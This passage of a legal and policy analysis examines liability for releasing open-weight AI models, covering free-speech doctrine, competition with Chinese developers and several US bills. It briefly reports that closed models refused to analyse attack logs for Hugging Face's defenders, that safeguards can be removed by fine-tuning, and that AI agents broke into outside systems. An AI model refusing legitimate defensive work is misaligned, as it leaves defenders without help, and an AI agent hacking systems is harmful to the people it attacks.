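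The letter does not mention liability. Its signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but arguments against a ban do not always apply to liability. A ban stops safe and dangerous releases alike, whereas someone liable for a model's harms can still release it if they expect to gain more than they might have to pay. The signatories' claims about the benefits and risks of openness are still relevant to whether an exemption from liability is worthwhile.

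Their claims about wider access and competition are convincing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely accepted them in the company's reply. The benefits also reach countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and data centres with specialised AI chips in only 30.

Their claims about security are more doubtful. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find flaws in an open model. The July attack on Hugging Face provides some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the best commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face turned to models it could run itself. This was a real benefit, but developers of closed models could also provide it by giving trusted defenders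 fuller access.

Attackers also benefit from widely available AI. Security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals who lack the skill to launch serious attacks would be among the biggest beneficiaries. In the reply from Anthropic, Amodei argues that the balance between attack and defence may be especially bad in biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver. Amodei does not regard this as settled, and wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would also help a liability system, because courts and releasers need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

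Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, Meta and Hugging Face gain when open models spread, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn that closer scrutiny of open models could help the largest companies shut out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei denies ever calling for a ban, and points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. Commercial interest doesn't explain every position, since OpenAI and Google both signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models.

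### Whether releases would move to China

The letter's signatories also warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The equivalent worry about liability is that American companies would stop releasing weights, Chinese companies would keep releasing them, and everyone would use the Chinese models.

Chinese companies have taken the lead in open-weight models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 47.7 on an index of general ability. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* gives a score of 53.9 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3. No American statute made releasers strictly liable at the time, so the lead must have other causes, though liability could still widen it.

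An American developer could not escape liability by moving its laboratory abroad, because courts where the injury happened can often hear the case. But victims find it hard to collect damages from foreign developers. A Chinese company with billions of dollars, but only $200 million within reach of American courts, would behave like the poorer releaser in the example. It would publish a model with a 1.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a strictly liable American competitor that could pay in full would refuse even at 0.5%. A treaty between the United States and China to enforce each other's judgments would reduce this difference, but Weil doubts that they could agree on one.

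The strength of the argument from competition depends on which models are already available. If a Chinese open-weight model can do everything an American one can, stopping the American release achieves very little. An attacker will use the Chinese model, and American users lose a domestic alternative. The argument is strong in this case, and it applies to most American open-weight models released so far.

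The case for liability is stronger if an American model is more dangerous than anything already available to download. The best closed models are still a few months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so releasing the weights of a leading American model could give attackers new abilities. Liability that prevented such a release might delay attackers' access to those abilities by only a few months, but that could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

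Gomes argues that restrictions on access push people towards unsupervised alternatives, and supports this mainly with evidence about chips. After the United States restricted exports, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people will break the law to get technology they want, but it is only indirect evidence about liability, which would not forbid anyone to download a model.

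American courts could still influence how businesses use Chinese models. A hospital supplier that builds one into its product has assets in the United States, and if it is liable for harm the model causes, it has a reason to choose a safer model or add safeguards. Such liability would not deter a criminal who downloads the same weights.

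## Free expression and liability for publishing model weights

Some defenders of open release say that publishing a model's weights is expression, so making the releaser pay for resulting harm restricts free speech. In the United States, they rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. They argue that computer code can be protected speech, that publishing weights is like publishing code, and that an award of damages can silence a publisher as effectively as a ban. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) concludes that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

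Some code is speech, and some awards of damages burden speech. It is more doubtful that weights are comparable to code, and no American court appears to have ruled on the question. Judging by related cases, a releaser would have a fairly good free-expression defence against liability for ideas expressed in a model's output, but a poor one against liability for what the model does when someone runs it.

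### Code that people read and code that machines run

The slogan "code is speech" comes from three appeals court rulings. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the code for an encryption method, but export rules required a government licence first. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the professor because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It left open whether the same was true of object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, though it is not a binding precedent.

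In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, even object code, but held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech.

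These rulings helped programmers less than the slogan suggests. When the First Amendment covers something, a court must examine any law restricting it, but the court may still uphold that law. In *Junger*, the judges sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were justified. Corley lost because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of any ideas the code might also convey.

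A recent case about printable guns is even less favourable to the slogan. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue it under the state's ordinary negligence and public nuisance laws. The state then made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that the publisher must show that the code communicates ideas in the way people use it. The court said judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

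The company lost because it had not explained what its files were or what they expressed, and had turned down a chance to add these details. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protection because it confirms that the First Amendment can cover code. But the judges also remarked that the First Amendment gives manufacturers no absolute protection from tort claims when defective code in their products causes damage. The decision did not depend on this remark, but a victim suing over a released model would quote it.

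The company has since asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with additional signs of expressiveness (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). At the start of December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

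### What weights express

An automated process sets the numbers in a file of model weights. No engineer chooses any of them to express an idea, and a person who opens the file can understand almost none of it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts weights with source code. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Under the Second Circuit's approach, much of what weights communicate would not count as speech because it goes to a computer.

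A releaser could reply that researchers study weights to learn how a model stores facts or why it refuses a request, and that they need weights to repeat one another's experiments. The cryptographers in *Bernstein* used source code in much the same way. This reply would be most convincing from a university that publishes a small model alongside a paper, and less so from a company whose model mostly attracts people who want programming help.

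A releaser could also argue that a model carries its developer's opinions, since developers decide what it should refuse and how it should discuss politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Barrett, concurring, thought that an algorithm written to remove posts with a particular message would carry out a person's expressive choice, but she was less sure about a company that leaves the judgment to an AI. By this standard, training a model to treat all religions with respect looks expressive, but the model's ability to write exploits does not, because the developer probably didn't intend it to express anything.

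Paradis (2024) is more worried about free speech, and argues that lawmakers' focus on AI models raises urgent First Amendment questions, at least for language models. People use these models to write and to find things out, and courts sometimes protect the tools of expression as well as the expression itself. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The same objection might apply to a law that singled out language models for harsh liability, but probably not to one that treated them like other software.

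These arguments apply whether or not a release is commercial, just as a newspaper keeps its freedom of speech when it charges readers. If weights are speech, Meta's are speech as much as a student's, and an exemption limited to noncommercial releases would leave out most of the expression it was meant to protect. The European exemption therefore makes more sense as a way to shelter volunteers than as a way to protect speech.

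### Damages for dangerous instructions

*New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) strongly supports the claim that damages can burden speech. The Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 libel award that an Alabama official had won against the newspaper, and held that the First Amendment limits such awards as well as criminal penalties. Character Technologies made a broader claim when it asked the court to dismiss *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide or homicide.

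The First Amendment does not block every damages award against a publisher. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a man could sue newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it, because the law on broken promises applied to everyone and affected the press only incidentally. Negligence law also applies to everyone, but courts are more careful when the alleged negligence is publishing something.

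In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they relied on the book to decide which mushrooms to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar to a chart.

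The same kind of technology could fall on either side of this line. If the insulin model in the earlier example calculates the wrong dose and the pump delivers it, the model resembles a faulty compass. If a general chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the releaser can point out that the encyclopedia's publisher was not held liable for the same mistake.

The leading case on instructions for crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders, and the Fourth Circuit allowed the claim to go ahead. But Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book and had helped this one. The court warned that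 in some cases the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse the information. Paladin settled before a jury decided the case.

That warning matters for open-weight models because a victim who sues a releaser for negligence will usually argue that the misuse was foreseeable. If a court regarded the weights as published information, the victim might have to prove that the releaser meant to help criminals, which is very unlikely to be true of a large developer. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and advertises the result for hacking looks much more like Paladin.

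### What courts have decided about chatbots

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment barred all of the mother's claims. The Middle District of Florida judge accepted part of this argument. A chatbot has no rights of its own, but Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller can challenge a law on behalf of customers whom the law bars from buying beer. Someone who releases model weights could probably rely on downloaders' rights in the same way.

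The company still had to show that the chatbot's words were speech. It compared them to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but the judge found that it had not explained how they were alike. The judge cited Justice Barrett's doubts about AI and was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could try again with more evidence. The judge also did not decide how much protection the output would receive if it was speech.

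*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech organisation FIRE, called for an immediate appeal. It argued that the judge had viewed speech too narrowly and misused Barrett's opinion, and that early rulings on a new technology have lasting effects. The case then settled without an appeal.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar worry, that without free-speech protection a government could force chatbots to recognise only two genders. This is a serious objection to laws that dictate answers, but it has much less bearing on a claim that a company carelessly released a model that someone used to shut down a hospital.

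Later cases have not settled the question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a court ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements its AI made. Defamation law already allows suits over some false statements, so a claim like this could succeed even if AI output is speech. In the case over the shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360. The court does not appear to have ruled on this.

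All of these cases concern the words a model produces, not the release of its weights. A court could hold that the words are speech and still treat the weights as equipment. People use printers to produce speech, but a manufacturer is still liable for the damage if a defective printer catches fire. A court could also decide that a university expressed something by publishing weights for other researchers to study, even if nobody means anything by the text the model later generates.

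### How closely a court would examine the law

If the First Amendment does cover a release, how strictly courts review a law imposing liability depends on the law's purpose. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target particular ideas. The government must then have a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Such laws need only an important purpose, and they must not burden much more speech than necessary. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both chose intermediate scrutiny for code because the government was concerned with what the code could do.

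A claim that an AI agent broke into a hospital's network is about what the model did, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most, and protecting hospitals is plainly an important government interest. A claim that a model explained how to grow a dangerous virus is harder to classify, because the user has to read, understand and act on the explanation, as with a book. In *Corley*, the court gave little weight to the brief human action that sets a program running, but following a laboratory protocol takes far more than a click. A free-speech defence may therefore be weakest for cyberattacks and strongest for biological weapons, even though a biological attack could kill many more people.

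A releaser might still lose the biological case, because preventing mass death is about as compelling a purpose as a government can have. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the advice consisted of speech. But that law applied only to help coordinated with a group, and a releaser publishes its weights to everyone.

Legal scholars disagree about how much of an obstacle the First Amendment would be. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment objections to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill from 2024, "quite weak", including one about distributing weights, although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, see significant constitutional limits on the government's power to control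 AI, and accept that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection. They focus on licensing models and classifying research, which could stop people from publishing at all. American courts are generally more suspicious of such rules than of penalties imposed after publication.

### The European approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar guarantee. European courts mainly ask whether the law clearly authorises a restriction, whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or other people's rights, and whether it is proportionate to that aim. They spend less time deciding whether something counts as speech.

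An award of damages can fail this test. In *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that a libel award of £1.5 million violated Article 10, because of its size and because English law then had too few safeguards against excessive awards. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the court accepted an award of 320 euros against a commercial news site that had been slow to remove hateful comments by readers.

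A court applying this test to an open-weight release would probably consider how serious the harm was, what precautions the releaser took and how large the award was. A student facing ruin over a small model would have a better case than a company that ignored alarming test results. The court would also have to consider the victims, because the Convention requires states to protect life. Proportionality could therefore justify a cap on damages for volunteers, or a rule that they pay only for negligence, but it does not seem to require a complete exemption for anyone.

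European product liability law already exempts some expression. The preamble to the new directive excludes information from the definition of a product, and its examples include the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software". The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021, after a newspaper columnist recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes and an injured reader sued. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

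The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and according to its preamble, software can cause damage when it runs. Most people download weights to run them, so the argument that weights are also mere information would probably fail unless the releaser had published them only for study.

European courts may also hold companies responsible for what their AI systems write. Techdirt's *Liability* describes a Munich court's order that Google stop spreading false claims about two publishers through its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. A releaser differs from Google because it does not display the output to anyone. But if it defends itself by claiming the output as its own speech, it weakens that distinction and makes it easier for a victim to hold it responsible for the words.

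### The rules most exposed to challenge

In the United States, a rule that made releasers pay because a model expressed a particular opinion would be the most vulnerable to a free expression challenge. A rule that imposed damages for publishing weights without government permission would also be at risk if a court found the publication expressive, since it would resemble the licensing system in *Bernstein*. Strict liability for false or dangerous information is somewhat safer, but *Winter* gives releasers a good argument against it. Even a negligence claim could conflict with the warning in *Rice* if the releaser's only fault was publishing information that a criminal might foreseeably misuse. Very large punitive awards, such as those Weil proposes for near misses, would make any of these rules harder to defend in both Europe and the United States.

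Liability for deliberately helping criminals is much safer from free-expression challenges, as *Rice* shows. Liability for a model that malfunctions or breaks into computers is also much safer, especially if the same rule applies to all software, open or closed. The widow in the insulin example would be suing over a fatal dose, and her claim would not depend on any idea the model expressed. Freedom of expression gives hardly any reason to exempt the university group from paying her.

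## Bills that would make developers liable, and how they treat open weights

Some American legislators and campaigners want AI developers to pay for more of the harm their models cause. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let victims nationwide sue developers in federal court. Two Future of Life Institute bills from July 2026 are templates for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, covers only disasters, while the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* also covers smaller injuries.

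None of the three bills has a general exemption for free or noncommercial software, and all three would make it hard for a releaser to escape liability by arguing that someone had altered its model. They do less about releasers that have little money or are beyond the reach of courts. The White House and some members of Congress want federal law to limit the liability that states can impose.

| | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
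|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Anyone who develops an AI system, and sometimes its deployer | Developers of very large models | Developers, commercial hosts and deployers of capable general models |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, distress | Catastrophic harm only | Whatever the state's product liability law covers |
| What the victim must prove | Carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty, and causation | Causation and, for released weights, probably foreseeability | A defect and causation |
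| Releaser's defence if someone altered the model | The change was unauthorised and unexpected, and was the only cause | No specific defence | The releaser must prove that the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm |

### The AI LEAD Act

American strict product liability normally applies only to commercial sellers, and the AI LEAD Act would drop that limit. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for personal use, commercial use or use by someone else. A student who posts a small model would meet this definition, as would Meta. Strict liability would depend on a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", so giving the model away would not be a defence.

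The widow in the insulin example could therefore hold the university group strictly liable, however careful it had been. The bill also covers distress and damage to reputation, so it would help people whom the European directive leaves out, such as someone humiliated by a fake nude image.

The bill may not help the hospital. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Since the bill elsewhere lists individuals separately from corporations, a court might decide that a company cannot sue for its own losses.

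A victim who alleges careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an open-weight model, the alternative could be a version trained without the dangerous material, because the bill treats the choice of training data as part of the design. It is less clear whether the same model kept on the developer's servers would count, since that changes how the model is distributed but arguably not its design. The bill is also somewhat unclear about whether strict liability claims need an alternative design.

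A strictly liable developer avoids liability if a "substantial modification" was the sole cause of the harm. The modification must change the system's function or purpose, and the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it when the system left its control. An open licence authorises people to modify a model, and every large developer anticipates that some of them will remove the safeguards. A developer that released open weights would therefore struggle to use this defence after an attack on a hospital.

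The same definition could accidentally protect the person who removed the safeguards. The bill makes a deployer who substantially modifies a model liable as a developer, but a change that the releaser authorised or anticipated does not count as a substantial modification. The victim would then need another argument, perhaps that this person designed the altered model, since the bill includes fine-tuning in "design".

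The deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. An American company that built Kimi K3 into a medical device might then be liable for Moonshot's mistakes as well as its own. It could try to recover the money from Moonshot, but might have no more success than the victim. This rule gives businesses a good reason to prefer models from developers within the jurisdiction of American courts.

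The rule is much less useful after a deliberate attack, because the deployer is then usually the attacker. It could also be harsh on individuals, because the definition of a deployer includes people who run a model for their own purposes. Someone whose home assistant wiped a neighbour's files, for example, might be held liable in place of a Chinese company worth billions.

Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making their systems available there. This would spare victims the months it can take to deliver papers through China's government. It would not help them collect damages, because the developer need not keep any money in the country. If a developer ignored the rule, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying its systems in the United States, but the order would not remove weights that people had already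 downloaded. The rule has no exception for small developers, so a student in Lisbon would apparently need an American agent before posting a model that Americans could download.

The bill would apply to every lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the release and the injury had happened years earlier. That would help people already harmed by released models, but it could not make those releases safer, and it would expose volunteers to a risk they had no chance to consider. Their licences would probably not protect them, because the bill makes unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

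The bill's sponsors seem to have been thinking of companies. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes Durbin's argument that lawsuits will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind, and the bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. That argument doesn't require strict liability for a student who releases a model. Congress could remove strict liability for small noncommercial releasers, keep negligence, and lose very little deterrence or compensation.

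### The ARCH Act's clause on released weights

The ARCH Act would cover almost no volunteers. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run (a threshold each state may change) and that develop, maintain or control a model capable of catastrophic harm. A charity with such a model would be liable on the same terms as a company.

The bill declares that developing, training and releasing these models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil wanted courts to reach the same conclusion through existing doctrine. The victim would have to prove only that the model caused a catastrophe, not that the developer was careless or the model defective. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can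 add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so 100 separate deaths might qualify.

The hypothetical hospital attack, which caused 100 million euros in losses, would probably not qualify unless a court treated one hospital's computers as critical infrastructure. Its victims would have to rely on ordinary law, which the bill leaves in place.

The bill is unclear about how much a developer that releases open weights would owe for a larger attack. Its general rule makes a developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that its model causes. A separate clause makes anyone who releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from that model or its derivatives within five years of release. If a company published its weights in 2027 and terrorists used an unaltered copy to kill 200 people in 2033, the company would owe nothing under the weights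 clause but could be liable for all of the harm under the general rule. The bill does not specify which provision prevails.

A court would probably apply the clause on weights rather than the general rule. Courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one, and they try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. If the general rule governed every release, the clause would add almost nothing, because the bill already makes developers jointly liable for models that others derive from theirs. But victims would have a reasonable argument for applying the general rule, because the bill's stated purpose is to give people a remedy without proof of fault, and the clause does not expressly limit that rule.

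If the clause does limit the general rule, the bill treats developers that release their weights more leniently than those that keep them. A closed developer would be liable for unforeseeable disasters, with no five-year limit, even though, unlike a releaser, it can withdraw a dangerous model. Anyone worried about irreversible releases would probably not want that result.

A time limit by itself is easier to defend. Without one, a releaser could never know when its exposure to liability had ended, and after five years an attacker would probably have better models to choose from. The drafters could clarify in one sentence whether the limits override the general rule. They should also define "high-capability AI model", which the clause uses instead of the defined term "frontier AI model", perhaps because it was left over from an earlier draft.

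The bill leaves unclear whether the releaser is liable when a criminal deliberately misuses the model. It rules out the defence that the AI acted by itself, but the releaser could still argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. Deliberate misuse is the most likely way for an open-weight model to cause a catastrophe, so a bill meant to compensate the victims should address it.

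Only developers above the threshold can be liable under the ARCH Act. Hosts, integrators, deployers and accredited universities are exempt, though a victim could still sue them for negligence. The exemption for universities has little effect, because it applies only if the university is not itself one of the large developers responsible for the model, and such a university could not be liable under the bill anyway. A university that trained an enormous model and published the weights would apparently have no protection.

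Concentrating liability on the developer makes sense if the developer is rich. The bill also lets victims sue more than a thinly funded subsidiary, because it counts anyone who controls a developer's AI work through day-to-day management as a developer. But the victims of an attack that caused $10 billion in damage could still collect only what those defendants had, and the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

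### The companion product liability bill

The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would cover many more people than its name suggests. It applies to a developer that has crossed the compute threshold or that develops, maintains or controls a "frontier" model, whereas the ARCH Act requires both. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and reasoning, and could cause a single death, a substantial injury or severe psychological harm if it operated without meaningful human control. Many small chatbots might meet that description, and a hobbyist who publishes an altered version of one might count as its developer.

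The bill excludes models designed and deployed exclusively for a single task in a constrained environment. The insulin model might fall under this exclusion because it was built for one well-defined task. If so, the makers of a model that controls a drug dose would not face strict liability under the bill, even though the volunteer behind a small general chatbot could.

The bill would largely reverse the rule in *Robinson*, the New York case about the moulding machine, for models it covers. A developer that blames a later alteration would have to prove that it was substantial and caused the harm. An alteration does not count as substantial if the developer knew, or should have known, that the release would make it possible. Developers know that people with the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests, so this defence would rarely succeed. It might still work if someone had added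 a dangerous ability that nobody could have predicted.

Under the bill, the victim would still have to show a defect. Courts would have to consider how well the developer tested the model before release, including whether independent experts tried to remove its safeguards through fine-tuning "where weights are or may be released". This is sensible, because a developer that tested only the version with its safeguards intact would know very little about the versions that criminals were likely to use.

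Other factors are much harder for a releaser to satisfy. Courts would have to consider whether the developer monitored the model after deployment, controlled access to it and could update or withdraw it. They would also have to consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard. The bill would allow one judge to decide that these factors matter less for a model that people run privately, and another to decide that publishing the weights of a capable model almost always makes it defective. This would make it difficult for a developer to know in advance whether it could release a model safely.

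The record-keeping rule raises a similar problem. Developers must keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for six years, and a court may hold missing records against them. Test results would help a victim find out whether the releaser had ignored a warning. But a releaser has no logs from copies run on other people's computers, and it would have to persuade the court not to penalise it for lacking records it could never have made.

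Unlike the ARCH Act, this bill covers hosts. A business that makes a model available by hosting it is a distributor, and it shares liability for a defective model to the extent that its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Hugging Face could therefore be liable for offering a dangerous model, though it could still rely on Section 230 because a state law cannot override a federal one.

### The two bills about AI agents

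In autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, members of Congress proposed two bills about AI agents. Some lawyers doubt that current law covers such break-ins. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible. Paul Ohm was more optimistic about tort law but still urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call.

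Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over their agents. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

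For a freely released model, the result would depend on who counts as the agent's developer. A small company might download Alibaba's Qwen, add software that lets it browse the internet and send emails, and use it to collect debts. If the agent then broke into a customer's bank account, a law that treated Alibaba as the developer would make it pay without proof of carelessness. If the law instead treated the small company as the developer, Alibaba would not be liable, and the customer might collect nothing. Liability that covers only an agent's own misconduct would also be less useful against a criminal who asks a model to write malware and then runs the malware personally.

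Hawley's second proposal, with Senator Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law. Its status was briefly unclear because, on 1 October, Graham reported that the senators had introduced it, while Roll Call reported that they had yet to do so. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

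At a hearing, Hawley gave the example of an AI product that crashes a hospital's emergency room and argued that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Reports differ on what a victim would have to prove. According to Roll Call, Hawley wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

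The choice between recklessness and reasonable care could matter a great deal in a case over GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights to strengthen the model's safety controls, so a victim would find it hard to prove that the company was reckless. But researchers easily got past those controls, and a jury might well decide that they were not reasonable. Under either standard, limits built into the training data should count for more than refusals that anyone can train away. The bill covers hacking, so neither standard would help the family of someone killed by a biological weapon. An American who won a case against Z.ai would also still have to collect damages from a company based in China.

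### Federal limits on state liability

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress for a single national policy on AI. Under these recommendations, states could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but could not regulate AI development or hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models" (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). The White House also wants Congress to avoid open-ended liability that might produce excessive lawsuits, according to The Fulcrum.

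If Congress turned the recommendation on third parties into law, it could create a much larger liability gap than the European exemption does. Unlike that exemption, a broad American rule would protect commercial releasers and could block negligence claims under state law. The family of a patient killed in the hospital attack might be able to sue only the attacker. The rule would not affect the widow in the insulin example, since nobody used the pump unlawfully.

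Much would depend on the wording. The family would argue that it was suing over the releaser's own carelessness in publishing a model with weak safeguards, while the releaser would argue that it was being held liable for the attacker's crime. Tran expects these two kinds of liability to be hard to separate for AI, because the developer's design and the user's instructions together produce the result. Tran also thinks states would respond by writing narrower safety laws that are easy to defend, and might drop broader duties such as continuing to monitor a model.

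Congress gave gun makers and dealers this kind of protection in 2005, with a law that blocks most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their products. One exception allows suits against a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. A similar exception for AI might preserve claims against a releaser that broke a law requiring it to test its models.

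Trahan had earlier supported a different limit on the states in the Great American AI Act, a draft of which she and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte published in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties, but these penalties normally go to the government.

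A state's ARCH Act would be an obvious target for such a law because it declares the development of large models abnormally dangerous. Ordinary negligence law would probably still apply, since it does not single out AI. The draft had supporters in both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

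Other federal proposals would both limit state rules and impose new duties on developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March draft of the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The bill would override some state rules but let states adopt stronger protections.

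In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with its own duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-month.

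The power to block a release would be especially valuable for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. But it might rarely apply to them if it covered only the most capable models and the best open-weight models were still a few months behind. It also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China.

For victims, the most important question about the duty of care is who could enforce it. If victims could sue for a breach of it, they might have a clearer claim than they have now. If only the government could enforce it, and the bill also displaced victims' claims under state law, they would be worse off than they are now.

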